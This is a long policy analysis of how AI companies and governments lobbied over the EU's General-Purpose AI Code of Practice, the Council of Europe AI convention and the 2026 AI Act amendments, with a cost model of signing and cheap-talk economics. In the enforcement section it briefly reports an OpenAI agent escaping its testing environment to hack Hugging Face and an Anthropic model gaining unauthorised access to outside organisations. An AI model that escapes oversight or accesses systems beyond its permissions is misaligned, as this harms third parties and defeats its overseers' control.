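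Microsoft wanted to remove the description of the models and methods used to make synthetic data, which is material generated by another AI model. A model trained on such material can pick up the faults of the model that produced it, and leaving out the description would make those faults harder to trace. William Fry, another law firm, reports that the final form tightened the requirements on the origin of training data and drew clearer distinctions about synthetic data.

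Microsoft had a better legal case against reporting the computation needed to run a model, arguing that the Act covers only computation used in development. The figure is still useful, because running a model with more computation can make it more capable. But that reason is weaker for models without systemic risk, which the form also covers. According to William Fry, companies must now report computation for training and for use separately, so the chairs did not accept the objection.

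The change on architecture was mostly in the wording. Microsoft wanted to describe a design's key effects on a model's behaviour, which would help officials concentrate on risk but would not tell them how the model achieves those effects. The final Code drops the reference to departures from standard designs, but companies must still keep a detailed description of the architecture for the AI Office and state in their reports how a model differs from others they have released.

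The CAIDP, a non-profit group that took part in three of the working groups, thought the third draft already asked for too little. It complained that companies had to disclose only "contact details" and that everything else of substance was optional. The CAIDP was right about information for the public, which the draft only encouraged companies to disclose, but it overlooked what they had to document for authorities and for the firms that build on their models. Microsoft and the CAIDP were partly arguing about different audiences. The chairs could have published more of the harmless facts without exposing anything sensitive.

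The copyright request is hard to classify because its wording is ambiguous. Microsoft may have wanted to limit opt-outs to robots.txt and formal standards, or to remove such limits. The final text does neither. It covers other signals, but only once they are standardised or widely used.

### The unsigned paper on the second draft

The earlier *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, register number SG2503310326, had already made Microsoft's main complaints. It opposed compulsory external assessment, called for limiting the list of risks to those that companies can deal with in the model itself, and preferred ranges to precise figures. Another organisation probably filed it, since it is not among the seven papers in Microsoft's register entry on the AI Act, but that is not enough evidence to count it as a request from a second developer.

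Microsoft's requests are easier to check than those in the earlier, unsigned paper because Microsoft usually named a measure and proposed a change. The unsigned paper mostly contains requests for general qualities such as proportionality. Its more specific points include an objection to performance indicators, which the chairs removed in the third draft, and a request that only "reasonable efforts" be required for third-party datasets, wording that the third draft adopted.

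It also complained about having to report every six months. In the third draft, the chairs replaced regular updates with a duty to update a report when the risk had changed materially. The final Code restored the six-month interval for a company's most capable models, with some exceptions, such as when a model's capabilities have not changed. Comparing only the second and third drafts would therefore make this look like a success for the industry.

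## Pressure through governments

Microsoft sent its paper on the third draft to the German economics ministry, which was not writing the Code. A government can press the Commission in ways a company cannot. When states negotiate a treaty or an EU law, a government can do even more for a company, because it can propose an amendment, vote on it and reject the final text.

Requests that companies make through governments are hard to trace. A company talks to a ministry, the ministry forms a national position, and the negotiating papers show only that position. The government may also have wanted the same thing for its own reasons, such as limits on its legal powers or the hope of building an AI industry at home. A match between a company's request and a government's proposal is therefore weak evidence that the request led to the proposal.

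### Private companies in the Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe's convention binds states, so it can affect companies only through national law. The main dispute was over whether every state that joined would have to apply it to private companies as well as public authorities.

Accounts of the first draft, from 2022, disagree on whether it covered the private sector. Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* describes it as covering only systems operated by the public sector. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a business federation that attended as an observer, reported in *Second Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that it covered private activities too. The Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft* (2022) supports the ICC's account. In it, the Council of Europe's own anti-racism commission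 regretted only that the stricter rules were limited to the public sector.

The clause then went through these versions:

| Date | Treatment of private companies |
|---|---|
| January 2023, revised draft | Covered "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors" |
| Around 1 June 2023, American proposal | Left out unless a state chooses to include them |
| July 2023, working draft | Covered, with no distinction between public and private |
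| December 2023, draft with options | A: covered equally. B: states take "appropriate steps". C: covered, but states address the risks "progressively" |
| March 2024, final text | States "shall address risks and impacts" and declare how |

The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) offered less complete protection than its scope clause suggests. Its main article on private actors concerned essential services such as health, housing and finance, and relied on existing duties under national or international law. The July version, the *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), was broader, but its scope article was a proposal by the chair that the committee had not yet discussed. The December draft of the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*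 was the first of these drafts to show how much the states disagreed.

The United States wanted the treaty to bind only public bodies. *EU's AI ambitions at risk* (2023), a Euractiv article, quotes the American proposal, under which a state could "declare the extent to which this Convention shall apply within its jurisdiction" beyond its own use of AI. A state that declared nothing would have had no duties concerning companies. The EU preferred an opt-out, with the treaty covering companies unless a state publicly exempted them. The legal effect could be the same, but an opt-out would have embarrassed a government that used it.

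Treaty talks stalled at a meeting in January 2024. According to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024), the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign a treaty with binding duties on companies. Negotiators settled the text in March.

Article 3 of the final convention, as reproduced by the Council of the EU (2024), requires states to apply the treaty to public authorities and to private actors working for them. For other private actors, states must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. Each state declares whether it will do this by applying the treaty's principles and obligations or by taking other appropriate measures.

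Suppose a bank's AI system wrongly refuses someone a loan. In a state that has chosen to apply the treaty's obligations to companies, the customer should have access to an effective remedy. A state that has chosen other measures could issue guidance to banks and argue that this addresses the risk.

Drawing partly on interviews with people involved in the talks, Hoxtell (2025) concludes in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* that the American opt-in approach prevailed. That is broadly right, but the final text is stricter than the American proposal of 2023 because it requires states to do something about private companies. It is still weaker than the earlier drafts, since the treaty was meant to protect people's rights and private systems can also violate those rights.

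Supporters of the compromise could argue that a looser treaty would protect more people if more states joined. Many EU governments accepted this argument, and they gave up little by doing so because the AI Act already bound companies in their countries. So far the gain has been small. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan signed, but by October 2026 only the EU, which had wanted the stronger wording, had ratified.

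### Who was kept out of the drafting

In September 2022 the United States proposed that only the EU and states that might join the treaty should draft it. Canada and the United Kingdom spoke in favour. ICC's *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that the committee never formally approved the idea, although the minutes recorded it as approved. When delegates returned to the question in January 2023, Slovenia and Austria were among those who wanted to draw on outside expertise. The United Kingdom and the EU then suggested upholding the decision, and the other delegations agreed. The EU therefore shares responsibility for the closed drafting, which some critics blame on Washington alone.

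Officials told Hoxtell that a states-only group would work faster and allow franker discussion, since countries' positions had been leaking. Outsiders could still comment on drafts in writing and speak at the larger plenary meetings, but they had little time to prepare.

The exclusion applied to companies as well as civil society. Meta and Microsoft attended the January meeting and lost access to the drafting group. Companies and civil society groups could still approach their own governments, but large companies usually have better access to ministries than rights groups do.

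ECNL's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023) reports that civil society groups wrote to the committee's chair in July 2023 to protest their exclusion. In ECNL's *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators* (2024), dated 5 March, groups warned that the treaty "risks giving companies a free pass" and asked that it cover the public and private sectors equally.

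The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, raised a similar objection as the last round of talks opened on 11 March. The EDPS (2024) belonged to the EU's delegation but publicly called the draft a possible "missed opportunity". The Council of Europe's ministers had asked for an instrument "of a transversal character", and the EDPS argued that a treaty limited to public authorities would contradict that mandate. The final treaty partly meets this objection by including a duty to address risks from private actors, but it does not contain the outright bans on certain uses of AI that the EDPS also wanted. The Council of Europe's own Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) regretted that the finished text did not cover public and private actors equally.

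Hoxtell credits civil society with the article on impact assessments and with a condition that national-security activities exempt from the treaty must still respect international human rights law. American negotiators did not seek the weaker option on every subject. They had wanted the treaty to cover national security, partly to keep out governments that abuse human rights, but the EU and other states refused.

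### What business asked for in Strasbourg

The two best-documented written requests from businesses do not ask for the exemption that the United States proposed. In comments from September 2022, collected by the Council of Europe, Microsoft welcomed the aim to "narrow the gap between public and private sector regulatory requirements". It asked for duties to be divided between developers and the organisations that use their systems, and for a definition of AI that excluded conventional software.

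A year later, the ICC (2023) took no position on whether the treaty should cover companies. It complained that it could not comment properly because the published draft left out the states' discussions of this. If the treaty did cover companies, the ICC wanted governments to consider "a combination of mandatory and voluntary appropriate measures". The option of "other appropriate measures" in the final text is close to this, but the United States had been trying to limit the treaty to public bodies long before the ICC's request.

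Hoxtell found that companies gave little input on the treaty because they realised early that it would not cause them problems. American companies expected no new rules from it, and companies in Europe would have to follow the AI Act anyway. The available evidence suggests that the US government acted for its own reasons, though companies could have lobbied Washington without leaving any record in Strasbourg.

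The main reason was legal. Congress had not passed a general law on AI, and the Biden administration could direct federal agencies by executive order but had little power over private firms. These limits explain the American position well, but not why the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan took the same side. They may have wanted the United States in the treaty, or the same freedom for themselves. Euractiv also cites an anonymous source who suggested that the Council of Europe's secretariat tolerated the proposal because it hoped for American money to promote the treaty.

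There is better evidence of business influence on the definition of AI. The July 2023 draft covered "any algorithmic system" that used certain computational methods and produced content or assisted decisions. Microsoft and the ICC had both asked for a definition based on the OECD's, and the December draft has one, describing a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The ICC's proposed amendment used an older OECD definition and does not contain these words. The drafters probably took them from the OECD's November 2023 revision, which EU negotiators were also using for the AI Act.

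This was mostly a technical correction, because the same system should not count as AI under one text and as ordinary software under another. But it disadvantages people harmed by simple scoring formulas, which may now fall outside the treaty. ALLAI, an organisation that works on responsible AI, had welcomed the first draft's broad definition because it focused on what systems do rather than on particular techniques.

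### OpenAI's paper on the AI Act

Companies lobbied much harder over the AI Act, which would bind them directly. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by use, so a system for choosing job applicants was high-risk and a spam filter was not. General-purpose systems fitted this scheme badly because they have no single use.

In September 2022, two months before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI sent a seven-page paper to officials of the Commission and the Council. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) reports that the company opposed treating general-purpose systems as high-risk in themselves. OpenAI wrote, "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," but accepted that customers could use the model in high-risk ways. A high-risk label would have required transparency, traceability and human oversight.

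In a statement to Time, reproduced in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lobbied for Amendments to EU's AI Act*, OpenAI said EU policymakers had asked for its comments. Perrigo contrasts the paper with the company's public calls for stronger rules. The contrast is fair, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a licensing agency for powerful AI to the US Congress only in May 2023, eight months after the paper. The company may have changed its mind, or it may have wanted licences for future models and light rules for the ones it was selling.

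The text that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023 created a separate and shorter set of duties for "foundation models", the term then used for large general-purpose models. It did not treat general-purpose systems as high-risk in themselves. Digital Watch's *OpenAI’s lobbying efforts* concludes that the lobbying succeeded and adds that OpenAI had encouraged the separate category.

OpenAI made its request first, and the text then moved in the direction it wanted. But lawmakers had a good reason of their own to make the change. A developer cannot arrange human oversight of a hiring decision when it does not know that a customer will use its model for hiring, so moving that duty to the firm that builds the hiring tool corrected a technical problem. Developers still needed some duties, because only they can test the model thoroughly or change how it behaves, and exempting them entirely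 would have diluted the law. Parliament therefore wrote separate duties for developers. The final law gave OpenAI the classification it wanted but still regulated its models.

### The three-country paper and the origin of the Code

By autumn 2023, Parliament and the Spanish government, which was negotiating for the member states, favoured stricter rules for the most capable foundation models. Their proposals included adversarial testing before release and outside audits afterwards.

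France, Germany and Italy objected. According to Brussels Signal (2023), they pressed the Spanish presidency to change course, and Parliament's officials walked out of a meeting in protest. In November the three governments set out their position in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). Rinke's Reuters report, *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation*, said they wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models and opposed "un-tested norms". Developers would publish basic information about their models in model cards. They would face no penalties at first, though governments could introduce them later if companies broke the code.

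The three governments argued that the risks lie in how people use AI rather than in the technology itself. Fifteen industry associations led by CCIA Europe, whose members include large American technology companies, made the same argument during the negotiations. They asked lawmakers to regulate only high-risk applications of foundation models. Both groups were defending the approach in the Commission's original proposal, so the similarity does not show that the governments copied the associations.

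Press reports at the time said two European developers played a large part in the governments' change of position. Euractiv reported that the French company Mistral was lobbying against binding rules with help from its adviser Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs. It also reported that the German developer Aleph Alpha had close contacts in Berlin. Both companies built the kind of model the proposed rules would cover.

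This makes company influence plausible, particularly in France, but the governments gave their own reason. They wanted Europe "at the forefront of the AI revolution" and thought that strict rules would hold back European developers. Industrial policy and company persuasion are usually alternative explanations, but they are hard to separate here because a government that wants a national AI champion will ask the likely candidate what it needs. Italy had no developer of comparable standing, so its support suggests that the policy also appealed to governments without a company to protect.

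The three governments won only part of what they wanted. They had proposed a code in place of legal duties, but the compromise of December 2023 contained the Act's two layers of binding duties, backed by fines. The negotiators kept the duties brief and left the details to codes of practice, which the AI Office would help providers and others to draw up. This arrangement led to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which explains how companies can meet their duties under the Act.

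The compromise also affected later arguments over the Code. The Act left out the outside audits in the earlier proposals, which gave Microsoft its legal argument against compulsory external evaluation in the Code. A limit in the parent law can be a valid legal reason to weaken a draft even if earlier lobbying produced that limit. That may have happened here, but no public record shows which government had the audits removed or whether a company had asked for it.

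Leaving technical detail to a code was a sensible correction, since experts can revise a code more easily than 27 governments and a parliament can amend a law. But omitting the audits weakened the duty on developers. The negotiators could have left testing methods to the Code and still used the Act to require that someone independent take part in the testing.

### The American letter against the Code

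In March 2025, before the Code was finished, Meyer (2025) reported in *Don’t water down Europe’s AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn* that lawmakers who had helped shape the AI Act feared the EU would weaken its rules under pressure from American companies and the Trump administration.

In late April, Bloomberg reported that the US Mission to the EU had written to the Commission and several European governments to oppose adopting the Code in its current form.

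Companies and the American government both thought the third draft too demanding, but they reportedly asked for different things. Microsoft had asked for changes to specific provisions. The Mission reportedly objected to adopting the draft at all, which is too general an objection to match with particular clauses. A government that dislikes the AI Act has less reason to want a workable code than a company that has to comply with the Act anyway and can benefit from one.

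The Commission did not abandon the Code, and the final text in July kept compulsory external evaluation. The chairs' concessions, such as removing the early assessment of each model, are closer to what companies requested than to anything reported from the letter. If the Mission sent the letter in April, it also cannot have led the chairs to make checks for discrimination optional, because they had made that change in March.

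The letter may still have helped companies by making their requests look moderate or by making a strict text politically harder to adopt. But trade policy is enough to explain why the Mission wrote it. The Trump administration treated European digital rules as barriers to American exports, and most of the companies affected by the Code were American, so the administration had a reason to object even if none of them asked it to.

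### The AI Act amendments of 2026

After the chairs finished the Code, the pressure shifted to the Act itself. On 7 November 2025, *EU considers weakening landmark AI Act amid pressure from Trump* (Nolan, 2025) summarised a Financial Times report that the Commission was considering softer rules after a backlash from large technology companies and the American government. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus 12 days later. This timing is consistent with outside pressure, but the late standards and the wish to reduce the burden on business could also explain the proposal.

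The hardest dispute in the 2026 negotiations was over AI built into products such as medical devices and toys. The Act divides product laws into two groups. Its high-risk requirements apply directly to AI in products covered by the first group, and take effect through changes to the product laws for the second. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*, Parliament wanted to move laws from the first group to the second, the member states resisted, and a night of talks ended without agreement. The Dutch MEP Kim van Sparrentak said that "Big Tech is probably popping champagne" while European companies that had prepared for the rules faced chaos. Negotiators reached a provisional deal by 7 May, according to Reuters' *Council & Parliament agree to water down AI Act* (2026).

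No documented request connects a frontier developer to the dispute over products, in which manufacturers had a more direct interest. In 2023, Parliament had defended strict rules for foundation models against three governments. The sides were reversed in the dispute over products, where governments resisted a change that Parliament wanted. A company that wants lighter rules therefore has reason to lobby both governments and Parliament, and a search of government records alone would miss requests made to members of Parliament.

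## The refusal to sign as bargaining power

After the chairs delivered the final Code on 10 July 2025, each company had to decide whether to sign it. Because a voluntary text needs companies' consent, they have leverage over its wording even if they never refuse to sign.

A company's leverage depends on what it would lose by refusing to sign. A company that stayed out of the Seoul commitments risked little more than its reputation, since no law backed them. Refusing to sign the Code is riskier because the AI Act binds every provider, whether or not it signs.

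### When it pays to sign

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the Code, if a company signs, the Commission will focus its enforcement on whether the company keeps to the Code. A company that does not sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act, for instance with a "gap analysis" comparing its own measures with the Code's. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models.

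A company that looks only at cost will therefore sign when:

*cost of following the Code ≤ cost of proving compliance another way + expected cost of extra scrutiny*

The last term covers staff time spent on additional requests, plus the added chance of a fine multiplied by the size of the fine. It excludes scrutiny that signatories would also face, because a company cannot avoid that by signing.

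The right-hand side is the largest burden the Code can place on a company whose signature the drafters need. If they need several signatures, the lowest of the companies' limits applies.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that proving compliance without signing the Code would cost company X €20 million a year and company Y, which has a large legal department, €10 million. Extra requests would cost either company €6 million, and a fine would be €200 million. Not signing raises the yearly chance of a fine by one percentage point under weak enforcement, an expected cost of €2 million, and by eight points under credible enforcement, an expected cost of €16 million. The drafters have a soft version of the Code that costs €25 million a year to follow and a strict one that costs €40 million.

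| Company | Enforcement | Ceiling | Signs the soft version? | Signs the strict version? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Weak | 20 + 6 + 2 = €28 million | Yes | No |
| Y | Weak | 10 + 6 + 2 = €18 million | No | No |
| X | Credible | 20 + 6 + 16 = €42 million | Yes | Yes |
| Y | Credible | 10 + 6 + 16 = €32 million | Yes | No |

Under weak enforcement, drafters must cut €12 million of duties from the strict version to get X to sign, and €22 million to get both X and Y. If enforcement is credible, they can keep the strict version as long as they need only X's signature, even though neither company likes that version any more than before.

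The calculation is crude. The drafters do not know a company's costs, and the company gains by exaggerating them. The cost of proving compliance another way also depends on the Code. If officials use the Code as a benchmark for everyone, making it stricter raises that cost and makes refusal less attractive. Some reasons for refusing also have nothing to do with the text, so redrafting cannot remove them. Nemitz and Oueslati wrote that American companies used non-signing to show support for a government opposed to European digital regulation.

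### Who signed and who refused

In February 2025, before the third draft of the Code was out, Meta announced that it would not sign. Nemitz and Oueslati took the timing as evidence that the decision had little to do with the Code's content. If they were right, the announcement should have given Meta no leverage, because drafters have no reason to make concessions to a company that will refuse whatever they write.

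But the refusal may not have been final. On 11 July, the day after the Code was published, Stieffatre's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models* reported that Meta and Google had not yet decided whether to sign and wanted to study the text. The chairs could therefore have believed during the spring that Meta might still sign. Later in July Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, confirmed the refusal. ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* gives his reasons as "legal uncertainties" and measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Meta had also stayed out of the AI Pact, an earlier scheme in which companies promised to start applying the Act's principles early. Agence Europe's *Meta notably absent among EU AI Pact signatories* reports that Mistral stayed out too, yet Mistral signed the Code, so a company's absence from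 the Pact did not mean it would refuse the Code.

CCIA Europe, whose members include Google, Amazon and Meta, said after the Code's publication that signatories "remain at a disadvantage compared to non-signatories". Google and Amazon signed within about three weeks, so either the association had overstated the burden or these members saw benefits in signing that it had left out. Chatham House thought many companies signed to avoid risking non-compliance or damage to their reputation.

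Google announced on 30 July that it would sign. Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice* quotes its view that the final version "comes closer to supporting Europe's innovation and economic goals". This suggests the late changes made signing easier, though a company that has just lobbied for changes has reason to welcome them in public. OpenAI was still examining the text on 11 July but was on the first list of signatories by 1 August. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) puts the number of names on that list at 26.

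xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must prove compliance on transparency and copyright in other ways. The Act does not clearly provide for this. Gil Gasiola (2025), in *The GPAI Code of Practice*, read it as allowing partial adherence only for companies whose models carry no systemic risk, which could leave out the safety duties. xAI did the reverse and left out the two chapters meant for every provider. The Commission listed it anyway. Gil Gasiola had warned that insisting on all three chapters might put companies off.

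A company can weigh the burden of each chapter separately, and xAI may have found the copyright chapter too burdensome. The rules on crawling websites were firmer in the final text than in earlier drafts. In a summary of Grok 4.5's training data published in July 2026, xAI wrote that it had not signed the Code and that it respects rightsholders' opt-outs directly, as Maynard reports in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*.

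In September 2026 the European Commission listed these companies as signatories of the whole Code:

- **Frontier developers:** Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.
- **Others:** AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, IBM, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER.

Including xAI, there are 22 signatories, four fewer than on the first list. Companies may withdraw at any time, but the list includes no reasons for the difference. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not on it.

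These decisions are limited evidence about bargaining. Meta's refusal shows that the chairs did not weaken the Code enough for Meta to accept it. A signature shows only that a company found the text acceptable, so Google or OpenAI might have signed something stricter. If some companies did see the final text early, as critics allege, they could have threatened not to sign unless particular clauses were changed, but no such threat is on record.

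### Whether the Commission needed the signatures

Ten days before the Code came out, Nemitz and Oueslati argued that the Commission was giving up leverage unnecessarily. Some people in the EU, they wrote, had made the signatures of large technology companies "the currency of the Code's success", which allowed providers to weaken the text by threatening not to sign. Yet the Commission could adopt the Code without any signatures, possibly in a stricter version, and make it the official way of assessing compliance. Companies that wanted to sell in Europe would have to meet the Act's requirements in any case.

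They added that American courts might treat a company's failure to follow the Code as negligence if its model caused harm. They also doubted that companies' protests were a good guide to what companies can do. Google once said it could not handle requests to remove personal information from its search results, but it now removes hundreds of thousands of items a year.

The opposing view, which CSIS put most sharply, is that a voluntary code written against developers' wishes would be pointless. Developers' agreement also matters in practice, because officials must judge each non-signatory's methods individually and there are few officials. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. If most developers follow one text,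 the Office can check them all against it.

Gil Gasiola took a position between the two, arguing that the Code's success would depend on whether it reduced companies' burdens and gave them legal certainty, but that it could serve as a benchmark even if some companies never signed.

Nemitz and Oueslati were right that the Commission had a legal alternative, and a regulator with an alternative should not bargain as if it had none. They were less convincing about how easily the Commission could have used it. The duties on providers were due to apply on 2 August, about a month after their article, and the American government already opposed the Code, so imposing a stricter version would have been slow and politically difficult. Still, the fear of a code that nobody signs justified winning over most of the frontier developers, but not making large concessions to any single one. The Code has continued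 to operate without Meta.

### Influence after signature

Companies can still influence what the Code requires after they sign it, because many of its terms are open to interpretation. The signatories have set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply the Code consistently. Joining is voluntary, and most signatories have joined, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*. The Commission publishes the taskforce's rules of procedure and list of members in a document called the Vademecum.

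Only signatories can be members, so by refusing to sign, Meta gave up a say in how officials interpret the Code. The simple calculation omits this further disadvantage. Civil society groups cannot be members either, although they could comment on the drafts.

How a text is interpreted can matter as much as how it is drafted. At the Taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, participants discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a company go ahead with a more capable model because a competitor has released a potentially unsafe one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all make some allowance for competitors in their safety frameworks. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the AI Office said companies should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. The report does not attribute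 positions to individual companies, so it is unclear whether any of them had asked for more freedom.

At the same meeting, the AI Office reminded companies of their copyright duty to let rightsholders find out which crawlers collect training data and whether those crawlers obey robots.txt. On both subjects, the officials held companies to the text, at least in public.

Companies will have a larger opportunity to bargain when the AI Office reviews the Code, which it must do at least every two years, so the first review is due by the summer of 2027. The Commission will send any new version to the signatories "for their consideration" and invite them to sign it. A company that dislikes the changes can decline the new version or withdraw altogether, which gives it much the same leverage as in 2025. How far the AI Office can resist will depend on how much of a disadvantage it is by then to stay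 outside the Code.

### The cost of staying out since August 2026

Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers besides fines that the Commission gained over providers in August 2026. The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself (with access to source code if necessary), and order measures ranging from reducing a risk to taking the model off the market. Christoph expected Meta to face a clear choice between joining the Code and accepting heavier scrutiny.

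The AI Office prefers to begin enforcement informally. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission calls technical dialogues with providers its "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, explained in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that some providers received no questions on safety because the Commission had already been in close dialogue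 with them. She said the copyright questions went to developers that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered informal enquiries.

Virkkunen's criteria concern a company's conduct and its earlier contact with officials, not whether it signed the Code. Signatories may still have benefited, since a company that works with the AI Office on the Code is more likely to be in close dialogue with it. The names of the companies that received requests are not public, so outsiders cannot check whether non-signatories received more of them.

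The subjects of the requests included how much access companies give to external evaluators, one of the duties companies had resisted most in the Code. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, says the AI Office now expects companies to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. If officials apply this consistently, a company gains little by refusing to sign, because it must match the substance of the Code anyway and do more paperwork to prove it. The Code would then serve as a benchmark, as Gil Gasiola predicted.

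The best-known cases so far involve two signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, summarising Euronews reporting). By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, although it said publicly only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, citing Bloomberg). Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests.

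Signing evidently does not protect a company from scrutiny after a serious incident, nor should it. But scrutiny that falls on signatories and non-signatories alike gives no company a reason to sign, so it does not raise the limit on what a text can demand. Borak mentions that a hacking incident involved a Meta model too, yet the reports of planned investigations name only OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta's incident may have been less serious, or its dealings with the Commission may be confidential. So far, though, no company is publicly known to have suffered consequences for refusing to sign.

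A signature is also not a reliable guide to who obeys the law. When Maynard compared the training-data summaries that the Act requires of every provider, Meta had filed one on the Commission's standard form and Anthropic and Mistral had not. Anthropic and Mistral had done so by August, when the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, reviewed providers' summaries. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), AIAL gave most of them a C for transparency and found vague or missing information in those from Google, Microsoft and Mistral, all signatories.

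Whether refusing to sign becomes riskier will depend partly on the Commission's willingness to fine American companies. Soares reports that when the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law in the summer of 2026, Donald Trump threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price". But companies cannot count on the time limit for fines running out. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules under which each of six kinds of investigative step would restart the five-year limit, up to a maximum of ten years. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so for those models the consequences of not signing have barely begun to apply.

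## What research on other fields says about business input

The AI texts are too recent for anyone to know whether the changes companies won in them did harm. Researchers have studied business influence for much longer in fields such as banking, food and tobacco. Economists have worked out how much a decision-maker can learn from an adviser who has something to gain. This research helps explain why officials listen to companies and when they should believe them.

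### Why officials trade access for information

In *Corporate lobbying in the European Union* (2002), the political scientist Pieter Bouwen described lobbying as an exchange in which companies give officials information they need and get access in return. The Commission mostly wants expert knowledge, which large companies are best at supplying. National governments care more about what their own industries want. This fits both the provider workshops on the Code and Mistral's reported influence in Paris.

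The theory predicts who gets a meeting, but not what happens to the text afterward. It also doesn't account for a company offering to sign a voluntary code in exchange for access, which it can do even if it has no expertise to offer the drafters.

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that "regulation is acquired by the industry" and mainly benefits it (quoted in Dickinson, *Law Proofing the Future*, 2026). In this classic account, established firms want strict rules that keep competitors out. Dickinson concludes that legislators should mostly leave AI to general law, such as the law on fraud and injury. That would give companies fewer new rules to capture, but it would also suit a company that wants no AI-specific rules. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) counts weak or missing regulation as possible capture too.

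Carpenter and Moss set a demanding standard of proof in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). Someone who alleges capture must say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interests, and show that the industry intended this shift and acted to cause it. The first step is difficult for AI because the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 different goals for regulation.

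### What an interested adviser can credibly say

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an adviser who knows the facts but wants a somewhat different decision from the person they advise. Nobody can check the advice, and the adviser faces no direct penalty for what they say.

Suppose drafters must decide how long a company gets to prepare for a new duty. Its engineers need between zero and ten months, with every value equally likely, and only the company knows the true figure. The drafters want to grant exactly that time, while the company wants one month more. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the time granted and the time it wants, so a two-month gap is four times as bad as a one-month gap.

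The drafters cannot trust an exact figure from the company, because if they did, the company would add a month. But a vaguer statement can be honest. Suppose the company says only "under three months" or "over three months", and the drafters grant the middle of the range, 1.5 or 6.5 months. A company that needs 2.5 months would like 3.5, which is closer to 1.5 than to 6.5, so it does best by truthfully saying "under three".

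The dividing line has to be where the company is indifferent between the two answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, call the line *a* and the company's bias *b*. The drafters' two decisions are *a*/2 and (1 + *a*)/2. At the line the company wants *a* + *b*, which must lie halfway between them:

*a* + *b* = ½ [*a*/2 + (1 + *a*)/2], so *a* = ½ − 2*b*

With *b* = 0.1, the line is at 0.3, or three months. With *b* = 0.25, the line falls to zero, so the company would say "long" whatever the truth, and the drafters would learn nothing.

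With more than two possible messages, each range must be longer than the one before by 4*b*, a rule given in *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) and derived step by step by Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*. If the first range has length *l*, the lengths of all *N* ranges add up to *Nl* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*. That sum must equal 1, and *l* must be positive, so *N* messages are credible only if:

2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1

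For *b* = 0.1, the left side is 0.4 with two messages and 1.2 with three, so at most two messages are possible. A bias of 0.01 allows up to seven. Because the ranges get longer as the reported difficulty rises, a company that admits a duty is easy can credibly give more precise information than one that calls it hard.

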